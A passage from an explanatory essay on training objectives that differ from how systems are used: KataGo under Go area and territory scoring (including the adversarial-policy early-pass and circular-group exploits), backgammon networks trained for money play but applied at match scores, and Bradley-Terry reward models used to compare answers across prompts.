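Switching a network between area and territory scoring is harder than changing its komi, because the procedure for ending and counting the game changes. Human players stop when neither has a useful move left, agree on which stones are dead, remove them and count. Self-play has no such agreement, so the rules have to determine which stones are dead through play alone.

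Tromp-Taylor rules are a simple, strict form of area scoring popular in computer Go. The game ends when both players pass consecutively. Each player then scores their stones on the board plus any empty region that borders only their colour. Every remaining stone counts as alive, so players have to capture dead stones before they pass.

Capturing dead stones doesn't lower a player's score under area scoring, but under territory scoring a player loses a point for each move inside their own territory. If Black needs three moves to capture a white stone that both players know is dead, and White passes each time, Black loses three points.

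### A charge for every move

In December 2017, nine months after Zen's losses under Japanese rules, lightvector proposed a way to avoid this problem. Each move on the board would carry a one-point penalty, but passes would carry none. After two consecutive passes, the players would enter a clean-up phase in which moves carried no penalty. After two more passes, the program would count the board by Tromp-Taylor rules and subtract the penalties.

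This works because the two counts differ in ordinary games when one player has played more stones, and the charges remove that difference. In NRICH's 7-by-7 game, the charges reduce White's area score from 26 to 7 and Black's from 23 to 3, which gives the correct territory margin of 4. Either player could then capture dead stones in the clean-up phase without changing the result.

Lightvector already planned to give the network the komi as an input, and thought the difference in moves played could simply be added to it. But the forum user moha pointed out that the two phases need different moves on the same board. Capturing a dead stone wastes a point before the first two passes but is necessary afterwards. The network would need another input to tell the phases apart, and learning both might make it weaker.

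Moha also saw a way to trick such a program in a real Japanese game. In the main phase, filling a neutral point gains one point of area but incurs a one-point penalty, so it is worth nothing. The clean-up phase has no penalty, so filling a neutral point is worth one point. A program that expected to collect several neutral points in the clean-up might overestimate its lead and needlessly give up points in its own territory. Bill Spight replied that leaving neutral points for the clean-up would normally be a mistake, and that programs already made larger mistakes in the endgame.

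Spight thought a simpler system called Button Go would probably be good enough for training. It uses area scoring but gives half a point to the first player to pass. Suppose Black leads by 7 by area. If Black filled the last neutral point, White passes first and Black's lead becomes 6.5. If White filled it, Black passes first and the lead becomes 7.5. These leads correspond to the territory leads of 6 and 7 that Zen's network could not distinguish, and a komi of 7 now separates them. Lightvector had already considered Button Go, but worried that it changes correct play in some common endings, often those involving a final ko.

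Another user, pookpooi, suggested keeping Chinese rules and training the program to win by more than it needed, with a komi of 0.5 when it played White and 13.5 when it played Black. That would give it a safety margin, but in a settled game it was winning by one point, it would evaluate every move as losing.

Robert Jasiek made the most sweeping objection, arguing that good territory rules of this kind cannot exist. He predicted pass-fights, in which players make pointless threats to avoid passing at the wrong moment. Lightvector asked for an example under the proposed rules, but Jasiek was too busy to work one out.

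### KataGo's Japanese-like rules

By 2019 lightvector was testing a fuller version. In *The most convenient computer territory scoring rules*, iopq asked how to train a network for games at a komi of 6.5, and lightvector replied that he had a formal version of Japanese rules precise enough for self-play.

In the thread *KataGo planned rules*, he listed the requirements for such rules. The players must settle everything by taking turns, without trying out a line of play and then taking it back. Every action must be a pass or correspond to a point on the board, which gives at most 362 choices on a full-sized board. The game must produce a result even if the players move at random, as an untrained network nearly does. A computer must also be able to apply the rules quickly.

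Official Japanese rules fail the first requirement. Under them, players settle disputes by hypothetical play, judging each group separately from the rest of the board. This matters most in a ko, where a player normally has to make a threat elsewhere before retaking a stone. For example, in a shape called bent four in the corner, the group is dead under Japanese rules even if its owner has ko threats that the opponent cannot remove.

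KataGo's rules replace hypothetical play with two clean-up phases. In both, after a player captures in a ko, the opponent must spend a turn lifting the ban on that particular ko before retaking, so threats elsewhere no longer help. In the second phase, each move also earns a point, which lets players capture dead stones without losing territory. For ordinary positions, this is equivalent to lightvector's original penalty for every earlier move. Another rule stops players from raising their score by filling neutral points inside a seki.

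The reason for having two phases shows that Jasiek was partly right. Suppose the new ko rules make a defensive move necessary. If the bonus began at the same time as those rules, the player who moved first in the clean-up could make that move without losing a point. Both players would then use up threats to avoid passing second, since that gives the opponent the first move. With two phases, players have to defend before the bonus begins, so they have no reason to fight over who passes second.

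Moha thought the draft was too complicated, and Jasiek later said that the finished rules were "not Japanese style". Lightvector answered by listing situations where he expected the rules to give the result Japanese players would want, including one he was still trying to fix.

Lightvector's *KataGo rules bug* (2020) describes a black group in a corner that is dead even though it can keep fighting over two kos. White should be able to count it as captured without playing another move, but KataGo's rules forced White to make an extra move and lose a point. White could lift the ban on a ko only when retaking would capture a single stone, but at the crucial moment it would have captured three. Lightvector changed this condition around the start of 2021.

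The correction created a small objective shift, because the updated program counts by the new rule while older networks predict results under the old one. According to KataGo's current rules page, networks trained before 2021, or early that year, may still misjudge this position. Lightvector had turned down a larger redesign partly because existing networks and training data had to remain usable.

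KataGo's rules also differ from the modern official Japanese rules on a rare shape called "three points without capturing". KataGo's rules usually give Black three points, as Japanese tradition did, while the official rules treat the shape as a seki unless Black settles for two points. A network that perfectly predicted results under KataGo's rules would therefore still be wrong about some games under the official rules.

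Mismatches like these can be too rare for the network to learn. Lightvector found an unusual chain of kos in which the draft rules would make White play an unnecessary move, but thought KataGo would misjudge the position only if it came up often enough in training. Otherwise, the network might still predict the correct result under Japanese rules by evaluating the position like a more ordinary one.

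### A seki that changes the winner

The corner seki in *A mysterious corner* is worth two points more to White under area scoring than under territory scoring, and this difference can change the winner. The seki also contains a neutral point that neither player can fill, so if there is no other seki on the board, Black's area lead must be even.

Black's area lead is Black's territory lead minus 2 for the corner, plus 1 if Black plays last. This formula reproduces the table Spight worked out.

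| Black's territory lead | Last to play | Black's area lead | Japanese rules, 6.5 komi | Chinese rules, 7.5 komi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | White | 4 | White by 0.5 | White by 3.5 |
| 7 | Black | 6 | Black by 0.5 | White by 1.5 |
| 8 | White | 6 | Black by 1.5 | White by 1.5 |
| 9 | Black | 8 | Black by 2.5 | Black by 0.5 |

With a territory lead of 7 or 8 points, Black wins under Japanese rules and loses under Chinese rules. White can be at most 1.5 points behind by the Japanese count and still win by the Chinese count. So once we include the neutral point, this seki cannot explain how Zen could have been 2.5 points behind against Mi while its network still showed a win.

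For these boards, a Chinese komi of 5.5 would give the same winners as the Japanese game. But without the seki, a territory lead of 6 normally becomes an area lead of 7, so Black would wrongly win at 5.5. The right komi depends on whether the seki survives to the end, which a player cannot know when choosing the komi.

KataGo seems to have learned part of this. The forum user Yakago compared the seki with another way of playing the corner and got these estimates of White's chances under Chinese rules.

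| Komi | Without the seki | With the seki |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 64.4% | 57.2% |
| 6.5 | 49.7% | 54.1% |
| 5.5 | 50.1% | 43.3% |

The seki moves the large drop from its usual place between 7.5 and 6.5 to between 6.5 and 5.5, because the margin that matters is now 6. The smaller drop that remains between 7.5 and 6.5 is also reasonable, since the seki may collapse later in the game.

KataGo's estimates of the score were less accurate. Moving from Japanese rules with 6.5 komi to Chinese rules with 7.5 komi should improve White's result by about 2.5 points if the seki survives, but KataGo's estimate rose by only 1.1. After allowing for the chance that the seki would collapse and for threats that lose points for Black, lightvector expected a rise of about 2. Yakago then had White capture a lone black stone in the corner under Japanese rules while Black passed. White's estimated lead fell by a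 point, which suggests that KataGo had been including something in White's score that Japanese rules do not count.

Lightvector attributed this error to the variety and rarity of seki shapes in training. He estimated that KataGo's score could easily be off by a third to half a point in complex sekis, and sometimes by about a point. The error does not come from a change of objective, because KataGo had trained under both kinds of scoring and received the correct rules as an input.

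Such differences also affect which moves are worth finding. For decades, analysts thought that perfect play on a 7-by-7 board under Japanese rules gave Black a 9-point lead. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) describes a probing cut that lets White hold Black to 8 points. The same line still gives Black 9 points under area scoring, so a program trained only with that scoring would have no reason to prefer it to the older lines.

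In one continuation, Black can play a move that leads to a seki in which White has two eyes and Black has none. Black then finishes 8 points ahead by territory but only 7 ahead by area. KataGo puts the fair komi for this board at 8 under Japanese territory scoring and 9 under area scoring, so the game is a draw under territory scoring and a White win under area scoring.

### The dispute over early passes

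In 2022 a dispute about rules arose over programs that could beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues had trained the programs to exploit a fixed copy of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The first program won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search.

This adversary secured a corner and scattered weak stones over the rest of the board. KataGo could easily have captured most of them, but it passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under Tromp-Taylor rules the scattered stones counted as alive, and the empty area around them bordered both colours, so it counted for neither player. The adversary won on the points from its corner. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, concedes that KataGo's high estimate of its chances was right "in a way", because capturing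 the stones would have been simple.

Critics in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* said that KataGo had won these games by any rules that people use. Some argued that the researchers had tested it under rules it was not built for. They cited *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, which says that KataGo trained under Tromp-Taylor rules "modified to not require capturing stones within pass-alive territory". If that exception covered the disputed games, KataGo's passes would have been correct under its training objective but wrong under the one used in the test.

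But the exception is narrow. A group is pass-alive only if the opponent could not capture it even by making unlimited moves in a row. Territory is pass-alive only if such groups surround it and the opponent has no room to live inside. The table shows what happens if KataGo surrounds most of the board, leaves hopeless enemy stones inside that area, and both players pass.

| Rules | If KataGo's territory is pass-alive | If it is not |
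|---|---|---|
| Human rules, with agreement on dead stones | KataGo wins | KataGo wins |
| KataGo's area rules in training | KataGo wins | KataGo loses |
| Strict Tromp-Taylor | KataGo loses | KataGo loses |

In the sample games, KataGo's territory was not pass-alive. One of the paper's authors replied in the discussion that the team had used KataGo's own training rules, and that KataGo would not have won those games under any area rules it had ever supported. A critic withdrew the objection after checking the definition. KataGo's option to pass more readily against people was off during the tests.

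Several people in the discussion noted that KataGo stopped making these passes when it searched further. This could happen whether or not the rules were the problem, because a search that looks at both players passing counts the finished board by the rules in force, and so could also correct a network trained under different rules. One person took the change as evidence that the rules were not the problem, but stronger evidence for this is that the training rules gave the same result as the test.

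The best explanation for the early passes is therefore that the positions were unfamiliar to KataGo. Its training probably included few games in which an opponent left so many hopeless stones around the board and then passed. Training under Japanese-like rules may also have contributed, since an early pass is usually harmless when a clean-up phase follows. That is only a guess, but researchers could test it by comparing how often the network passes in the same positions under each rule setting.

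The area rules in KataGo's training counted its human-like passes as losses, so it cannot have learned from those rules that the passes were good. One commenter argued that KataGo deserved praise for passing as a human would, which is a fair point about what its users want.

Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until its only legal moves were inside its own pass-alive territory. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. The restriction seems to have made KataGo slightly weaker in normal play, since the restricted version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search.

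The team trained a second adversary against the restricted version. It won by luring KataGo into building a large circular group and then capturing it, and none of its wins came from an early pass. It won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. It also won 72 per cent of 50 games against the unrestricted version when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group.

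The counting rules make no difference here, because KataGo loses so many stones that it loses the game by either count. A strong player on the team also learned the method and won more than 90 per cent of games against a KataGo program on the KGS server, under the conditions human players normally use. KataGo loses these games because it misjudges certain positions, such as those with looped groups, which still cause it trouble.

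Because the training labels were already correct for such positions, more examples could help. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions in which the trap was under way. By May 2023, the second adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that searched 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different version of the trap to win 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

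## Backgammon networks trained for money games and used in matches

In backgammon, moving from money play to a match changes the value of whole classes of wins, and those values can change again after every game. A one-point change in komi in Go has a narrower effect, because it reverses the results only of games that end with one particular margin.

Backgammon is a race in which two players roll dice to move 15 checkers each around a board and then off it, and the first to remove all 15 wins. The win is a gammon if the loser has not removed any checkers, and a backgammon if the loser also has a checker in the winner's home area or waiting to re-enter the board. In money play, these wins pay two and three times the stake. In a match, the players compete to reach a set number of points, and points beyond that number don't count. A gammon can therefore win the match for a player who needs two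 points, but it is worth no more than an ordinary win to a player who needs only one.

### Six probabilities and a set of weights

The free program GNU Backgammon uses the same neural evaluator for both kinds of play. Anthon, in *GNU Backgammon Manual V1.00.0*, describes it as based on money games without the doubling cube, a device for raising the stake. The evaluator estimates the probabilities of six results: a single win, a gammon or a backgammon for either player. The program then weights each probability by the value of that result:

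V_w(s) = Σ p_o(s) × w_o,

where p_o(s) is the probability of result o from position s and w_o is its value. In money play the values are 1, 2 and 3 points, with minus signs for losses. In a match, w_o is the match equity, the chance of winning the match from the score that the result would produce. The program looks this up in a table. Anthon recommends tables that come from simulated games between equally strong programs at every score up to 15 points from victory.

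Janowski, in *Take-Points in Money Games*, gives a position in which one player wins a single game with probability 0.47, a gammon with 0.17 and a backgammon with 0.01. The corresponding probabilities of losing are 0.31, 0.04 and 0.00. The money equity, or average result in points, is

0.47 + 2(0.17) + 3(0.01) − 0.31 − 2(0.04) = 0.45.

If only winning counts, the same probabilities give 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. The table adds two match scores at which gammons matter to only one player. The results are on a normalised scale, where a single win is worth 1 and a single loss −1, so they can be compared with money play.

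| Situation | Value of winning a gammon | Value of losing a gammon | Equity | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money play | 2 | −2 | 0.45 | – |
| Both need 1 point ("double match point") | 1 | −1 | 0.30 | 65.0% |
| Player needs 2, opponent needs 1 ("gammon-go") | 3 | −1 | 0.66 | 41.5% |
| Player needs 1, opponent needs 2 ("gammon-save") | 1 | −3 | 0.22 | 80.5% |

At gammon-go, for example, a single win ties the match and a gammon wins it. A player with a 0.47 chance of a single win and a 0.18 chance of a gammon therefore has a 0.47 × 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.415 chance of winning the match.

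Reweighting can also change which move the program chooses. *Train bots for DMP, GG, and GS play* (pepe, 2002), a post to the GNU Backgammon mailing list, quotes the backgammon expert Neil Kazaross comparing two plays that each win 55 per cent of games. The first wins a gammon in 15 per cent of games and loses one in 10 per cent. For the second, the figures are 10 and 5 per cent. The plays are equal for money and at double match point, but the first is better at gammon-go and the second at gammon-save.

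The Gammon Press' *Adjusting Checker Play to Match Score* (2020) compares two plays in a position reached after an opening roll of 6-3, a reply of 4-1 and then a 6-6. The attacking play wins about 0.5 percentage points fewer games than the quieter one but about 3.5 points more gammons. In a money game, the lost wins reduce equity by 0.01 and the extra gammons add 0.035, so attacking is better. At double match point, gammons add nothing, so the quieter play is better. A program with accurate money-game estimates could choose correctly in both cases just by changing the weights it gives to wins and gammons.

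### What reweighting leaves out

The six probabilities depend on how both players continue. In training, both sides valued gammons as money players do. At a match score where gammons have a different value, they would make different moves, and gammons would become more or less common. Reweighting changes the value of each ending but not how often it occurs, which is also the limitation of re-scoring old Go games at a new komi.

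Players were discussing this problem on Usenet in the 1990s. In *Maybe Mloner knows something*, Woolsey (1996) analysed a double he had offered when trailing 3–1 in a match to 5. The program Jellyfish simulated 10,368 games, and based on the results, his opponent would have a 59.7 per cent chance of winning the match after accepting and a 60 per cent chance after declining. Bob Koca pointed out that Jellyfish had played these as ordinary money games, although in the match only Woolsey's gammons had any extra value after the double.

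The difference was only 0.3 percentage points, so even a small bias or chance could have reversed the verdict. The standard error for that many independent games is about 0.4 points. Woolsey replied that he had only wanted to show that the decision was close. He thought specialised networks were unnecessary because programs could reweight the outcomes. Stephen Turner objected that a different strategy might produce a quite different share of gammons.

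Gerry Tesauro, who created the neural-network program TD-Gammon, had already trained a version of it for double match point. This version had no measurable advantage over the regular one with the gammon estimates switched off, at least when the programs looked only one step ahead. Tesauro had not tested scores at which only one player's gammons count, but guessed that reweighting would work reasonably well there too.

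He did not report how many games he used, which matters because the likely gain is small. Kazaross guessed that a network trained only for double match point might win 50.5 to 51 per cent of games against a normal one. An advantage of half a percentage point would take about 40,000 games to reach two standard errors. An advantage of 0.1 percentage points, which Kazaross thought would not justify the effort, would take about a million.

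Published results for one opening move show how much the probabilities can shift. With a roll of 2-1, a player can "slot", leaving a single checker on a valuable point in the hope of covering it next turn. eXtreme Gammon has published results for this move from simulated games at double match point, in *Opening at 1 away*, and at gammon-save. The first row of the table below uses the program's immediate estimate for money play, which *Janowski Formulars* reports for what appears to be the same position. The last column applies the gammon-save weights to each set of probabilities.

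| Source of the probabilities | Wins | Gammon losses | Implied chance of winning the match at gammon-save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate estimate for money play | 50.1% | 14.2% | 68.0% |
| Simulated games at double match point | 50.7% | 17.1% | 66.8% |
| Simulated games at gammon-save | 49.7% | 13.7% | 68.0% |

From the same position, the share of gammon losses is 3.4 percentage points lower at gammon-save than at double match point. Reweighting the double-match-point results would underestimate the player's match chances at gammon-save by 1.2 percentage points. The money estimate happens to be almost exactly right, perhaps because money players also try to avoid losing gammons.

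At double match point, the money estimate is 0.6 points too low, which is nearly as large as the 0.7-point gap between the slot and the next-best opening move. The mismatch between money training and match play may not account for all of the 0.6 points, because an immediate estimate also contains ordinary network error.

Simulated games correct some of the problem, even though they use an evaluator trained for money play. The program chooses each move using the weights for the actual score, so the finished games reflect play at that score. Searching a few moves ahead helps in a similar way, but less, because the search still relies on money-play probabilities for the positions where it stops.

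### Training for particular scores

Training a separate network for every score would take a lot of computation. Thyssen (2003), in *Training Bots At Match Scores*, was sure that specialised networks would play better, but saw no general way to use a few of them to cover all scores. Averaging a money network and a double-match-point network might work when gammons have an intermediate value for both players, but not when they are worthless to one player and very valuable to the other.

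Thyssen's alternative was to give one network the "gammon price" as an input, much as KataGo later did with komi. The gammon price is the extra value of a gammon divided by the difference in value between a single win and a single loss. It is 0.5 for money, 0 at double match point and 1 for the player who needs a gammon at gammon-go. Thyssen (2002) noted in an earlier post, *Train bots for DMP, GG, and GS play*, that this would avoid abrupt changes between networks at neighbouring scores. But it would require training positions at many gammon prices, and a network covering them all might play worse.

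Shaw (2003), in *Training Bots At Match Scores*, offered computing time to train a double-match-point network. He quoted a warning from another developer, Joseph Heled, that choosing the right training positions could make a large difference. Heled wanted to start from the existing network because training from self-play had stopped improving after several million games. The discussion ended without a result. When a user wanted GNU Backgammon to ignore gammons, Shaw (2020), in *Gammon*, advised setting up a one-point match. He wrote that anything more fundamental would mean retraining the networks.

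### The doubling cube

Before rolling, a player can offer to double the stake. The opponent either declines and loses the current stake, or accepts and gains the sole right to offer the next double. A network trained without doubling therefore has the wrong objective even for ordinary money play. Murat K (2023) made this objection in *New backgammon engine* to the developer of wildbg, a newer program that is also trained on money games without doubling. The developer did not plan to change the training.

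Instead, GNU Backgammon adds the effect of the cube afterwards, with a method that Rick Janowski published in 1993. Suppose a player who has been offered a double would win with probability p. Let W be the average size of that player's wins and L the average size of the losses, both before doubling. Declining costs 1 point. If nobody doubles again, accepting gives an average of

2[pW − (1 − p)L].

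Accepting is therefore correct if p is at least the take point, (L − 0.5)/(W + L). Without gammons, W and L are both 1, so the take point is 25 per cent.

This "dead cube" calculation gives no value to the right to redouble. The opposite extreme is a "live cube", where the winning chances change smoothly and each player doubles at exactly the point where the opponent is indifferent between accepting and declining. The take point without gammons is then 20 per cent. *Janowski Formulars* explains that a player with a 20 per cent chance will reach 80 per cent before falling to zero in one game out of four, and can then win the game by redoubling. This gives the player the 25 per cent needed to accept the original double.

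Janowski interpolates between the two extremes:

take point = (L − 0.5)/(W + L + 0.5x).

Here x is 0 for a dead cube and 1 for a live one. Janowski suggests a typical value of about two-thirds. GNU Backgammon applies the same idea to the value of a position,

E = (1 − x)E_dead + xE_live,

and uses x = 0.68 for most positions in which the players can still hit each other's checkers. Anthon notes that there has been little research on the right value.

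In Janowski's example, the player facing the double has a 35 per cent chance of winning, with W = 1.114 and L = 1.292. The take point is 32.9 per cent with a dead cube, 27.3 per cent with a live one and 28.9 per cent with x at two-thirds, so accepting is correct for money in all three cases. But the position came from a match to 23 in which the doubler trailed 20–9. The leader, Nack Ballard, declined the double, and Janowski reports that the analyst Bill Robertie judged this correct at that score.

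In a match, GNU Backgammon replaces points with chances of winning the match. It also has to account for the limited number of useful redoubles. Without gammons, the live-cube take point is

T_live = T_dead × (1 − T_opponent),

where T_opponent is the other player's live take point for the next double. Suppose a player who needs 5 points faces a double from one who needs 3. *Janowski Formulars* gives a dead-cube take point of 28.7 per cent and an opponent's take point of 33.4 per cent, so T_live is 0.287 × 0.666, or 19.1 per cent. With x = 0.7, the interpolated take point is 22.0 per cent. Simulated games from a long race agreed that about 22 per cent was just enough to accept.

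The cube can reduce the difference between money and match play. *Middle game cube benchmark* compares money play with a score at which both players need 3 points. With a dead cube and no gammons, the take point is 25.0 per cent for money and 30.2 per cent at that score. With gammons and redoubling included, the figures are 27.1 and 28.6 per cent. The right to redouble matters much more at other scores. According to *The five point match*, it lowers the take point from 35 to 26 per cent for a player who needs 4 points against an opponent who needs 3.

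### Measured errors at match scores

A correct decision in a money game can be a mistake in a match. *Milestones III, 2023* analyses an attacking position in which not doubling in a money game loses 0.078 in equity. At a match score where one player needs 7 points and the other 5, doubling is an error of 0.045. The program's own estimates show this difference once they are reweighted for the score, so the example illustrates the error from ignoring the score but doesn't measure the error that remains after reweighting.

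*Janowski Formulars* gives a better test of that error. A player who needs 4 points has a strong attack and doubles an opponent who needs 7. GNU Backgammon estimates that the opponent would win 33.96 per cent of games without the cube. Applying the formula directly gives a take point of 32.3 per cent, so the opponent should accept. GNU Backgammon's own live-cube figure would put the take point at 34.4 per cent, which suggests declining, but the program recommends accepting, by 0.032 in equity. Simulated games put the advantage of accepting at 0.038, so the program's decision was right. Two versions of nearly the same approximation still disagreed about it, and *Janowski Formulars* calls the underlying model "really quite crude".

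Backgammon Galaxy, an online playing site, ran a larger comparison using 1,721 positions in which users had made serious mistakes. For each position, it compared the programs' equity estimates, with and without a double, against long simulations. GNU Backgammon's immediate estimates differed from its own simulations by an average of 0.080. Looking four steps further ahead reduced the average difference to 0.037. But every test used the start of a 7-point match, where gammons are worth roughly what they are in money play, so errors specific to the end of a match would not appear in these figures.

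A comparison across scores would also need a suitable unit. Fortuitous Press' *E.M.G. Woes* examines three decisions in which a player who needs 3 points wrongly accepts a double. Each mistake lowers the player's chance of winning the match from 24.9 to 19.8 per cent, but GNU Backgammon reports different normalised errors for the three: 0.407, 0.203 and 0.136.

The normalised scale causes this difference. It divides the loss in match-winning chances by half the gap between winning and losing at the old stake, and that gap is about 25, 50 or 75 percentage points, depending on the case. The program makes its decisions using match-winning chances, so its play is unaffected. But averaging normalised errors could make a network look worse at one score than at another, even if its errors lose no more matches there.

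### Successor features and generalised policy improvement

Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn to act from rewards, has a general version of this reweighting. André Barreto and colleagues introduced it in 2017 under the name successor features. Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of measurable components:

r = φ · w.

The vector φ records how much of each component the step produced, and w gives the value of each component. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its successor features are the total amounts of the components that it can expect after taking action a in state s:

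ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The value of the action is then

Q^π_w(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w.

When the weights change, the program can recompute this value without further training. Backgammon without the cube is a special case in which all the components are zero until the game ends, when the component for the actual result becomes 1. With γ = 1, the successor features are therefore the six outcome probabilities, and w contains the money payoffs or match equities.

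The new value is correct only for the old policy π. Generalised policy improvement makes use of several old policies at once. For each available action, the program calculates the value under every old policy with the new weights, and then takes the action with the highest value found:

π_new(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψ^πᵢ(s, a) · w.

If every estimated value is within ε of the truth, the new policy satisfies

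Q^π_new(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ).

With perfect estimates, then, it is at least as good as the best of the old policies in every state, and it can be better than all of them. If each old policy was optimal for its own weights wᵢ, its shortfall from the best possible policy for the new weights is at most

[2/(1 − γ)] × [φ_max × minᵢ‖w − wᵢ‖ + ε],

where φ_max is the largest possible length of the component vector. The guarantee is therefore strongest when at least one old objective is close to the new one.

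The factor 1/(1 − γ) becomes infinite when γ = 1, so these bounds are no help in backgammon. A direct argument gives a useful limit for double match point if we ignore backgammons and keep the opponent's play fixed. Let q be a player's chance of winning and G the rate of gammon wins minus the rate of gammon losses. Money equity is 2q − 1 + G. If policy A is optimal for money and policy B is optimal at double match point, then

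2q_A + G_A ≥ 2q_B + G_B, so q_B − q_A ≤ (G_A − G_B)/2.

For example, if the money policy's net gammon rate is 2 percentage points higher, its win rate can be at most 1 percentage point lower. This helps explain why Tesauro found no advantage in specialised training. The money policy gives up wins only when it gets enough gammons in return, and reweighting should recover some of those wins.

Generalised policy improvement is another possible answer to Thyssen's question about intermediate scores. A program could keep networks for money, double match point, gammon-go and gammon-save, apply the weights for the current score to each network's probabilities, and choose the move with the highest result from any network. This would avoid averaging networks trained for very different situations.

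The guarantee, however, assumes that the environment stays the same, and in backgammon the environment includes the opponent. In simulated games at the correct score, the player who needs 2 points has a 32.0 per cent chance of winning the match after the slot in the earlier table. The probabilities from double match point would give 33.2 per cent, because they assume an opponent who makes no effort to avoid gammons. A real opponent has a reason to avoid them, so a program that used the higher value would overestimate the player's chances.

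The method also requires that the new reward depend only on components the program already predicts. Six outcome probabilities are enough for any match score if the stake is fixed. With the cube in play, the program would also need to predict the final stake and how often a player declines a double. Janowski's formula approximates this information. Similarly, reweighting can adapt a Go network from a komi of 7.5 to 6.5 if the network predicts the whole distribution of scores, but not if it predicts only wins at 7.5.

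If the known components can only approximate the new reward, an error of up to δ per step can change a policy's value by up to δ/(1 − γ). Predicting the old components more accurately would not remove this error.

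## Reward models trained to compare answers and used to score them

Reweighting works in backgammon because the network predicts each kind of result separately. A typical reward model gives each answer a single score, and the usual training method leaves part of that score undetermined.

### What the Bradley-Terry loss determines

To train a reward model, developers usually collect pairs of answers to the same prompt (the user's request). Annotators, who may be people or other models, pick the better answer in each pair. Developers then fit the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a positive strength, and the chance that an annotator prefers an answer is its share of the pair's total strength. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes each strength as e^r, where r is the answer's score. For answers y₁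 and y₂ to prompt x, this gives

P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 1 means 73 per cent and a lead of 3 means 95 per cent. The loss for one pair is

log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)),

and training adjusts the network to reduce its average.

Only the difference between the two scores appears in the loss. If we add a number c(x) to every score for prompt x, it cancels:

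[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The constant can differ between prompts. Suppose two answers to a cooking question score 3 and 2, and two answers to a legal question score 1 and 0. Subtracting 5 from both cooking scores leaves the loss unchanged but moves the cooking answers from the top of the combined ranking to the bottom.

A Bradley-Terry reward model learns the margin between two answers but not how high a good answer should score, which matters for some uses but not others. A Go network trained at a komi of 7.5 has the opposite limitation, because it has a built-in threshold for winning but its output doesn't give the margin.

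| Use | Does a prompt-specific constant matter? | Does the size of score differences matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers to one prompt | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Not in principle | Yes |
| Keeping the best answers across many prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Accepting or rejecting a single answer | Yes | Yes |

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the policy) writes answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty with weight β limits how far the policy moves from its starting version, π₀. The ideal result is

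π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised, but the size of the score differences still affects the policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used β = 0.05 in most of its reinforcement learning runs. At that value, a score difference of just 0.1 would multiply the odds between two answers by e², or about 7.4. A fully optimised policy can therefore strongly prefer one of two answers with nearly equal scores.

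Malik and colleagues also found that a reward model can suit one use and not another. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on their benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with success at picking the best of 16 answers. They then used 17 reward models to train a policy by reinforcement learning. The policy's average score on other tests was 54.1 before this training. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 all raised that average to around 60. Another, with a benchmark score of 72.9, was the best of the 17 at picking answers but raised the average only to 54.5. It was built on a different base model from the policy, which Malik and colleagues identify as the main cause of such failures.

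### Comparing answers to different prompts

Developers also use reward models to choose training data, which means comparing answers to different prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six reward models on 378 prompts with four answers each. People had rated every answer for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The 30 per cent of answers that each model scored highest had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model. Random selection would give 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73.

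Part of this success came from comparisons between answers to different prompts, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not require. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had other language models write 12 reference answers to each prompt, then subtracted the average score of those answers from the scores of the original answers. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was in a model trained on pairs. The constant that a pair-trained model adds to all its scores for a prompt is therefore not arbitrary in practice, perhaps because the same network weights score every prompt, so features that mark a good answer to one prompt also raise scores on others.

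The models' scores are also unreliable for comparing answers to different prompts. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, average human ratings hardly differed between prompts, but differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 per cent of the variation in the models' scores. A score threshold that kept 30 per cent of the answers in one half of the first dataset kept 26 to 35 per cent in the other half, but 46 to 60 per cent on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Some of that increase may be correct, since the HelpSteer2 answers came from different sources and may have been better, but the scores alone are not enough to tell.

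Ratings can supply the missing information, because a model trained to predict them is penalised if its scores for a prompt are all too high or too low by the same amount. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without a term that matched each prompt's average score to its average rating. With the term, the larger model selected answers rated 0.12 points higher but ranked slightly fewer pairs of answers to the same prompt correctly (75.3 per cent, against 76.1 without it). A developer who chose between the two versions by pairwise accuracy would pick the one that is worse at selecting data. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because a preliminary experiment in fine-tuning a model on data selected in two different ways found no difference.

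### Deciding whether an answer is good enough

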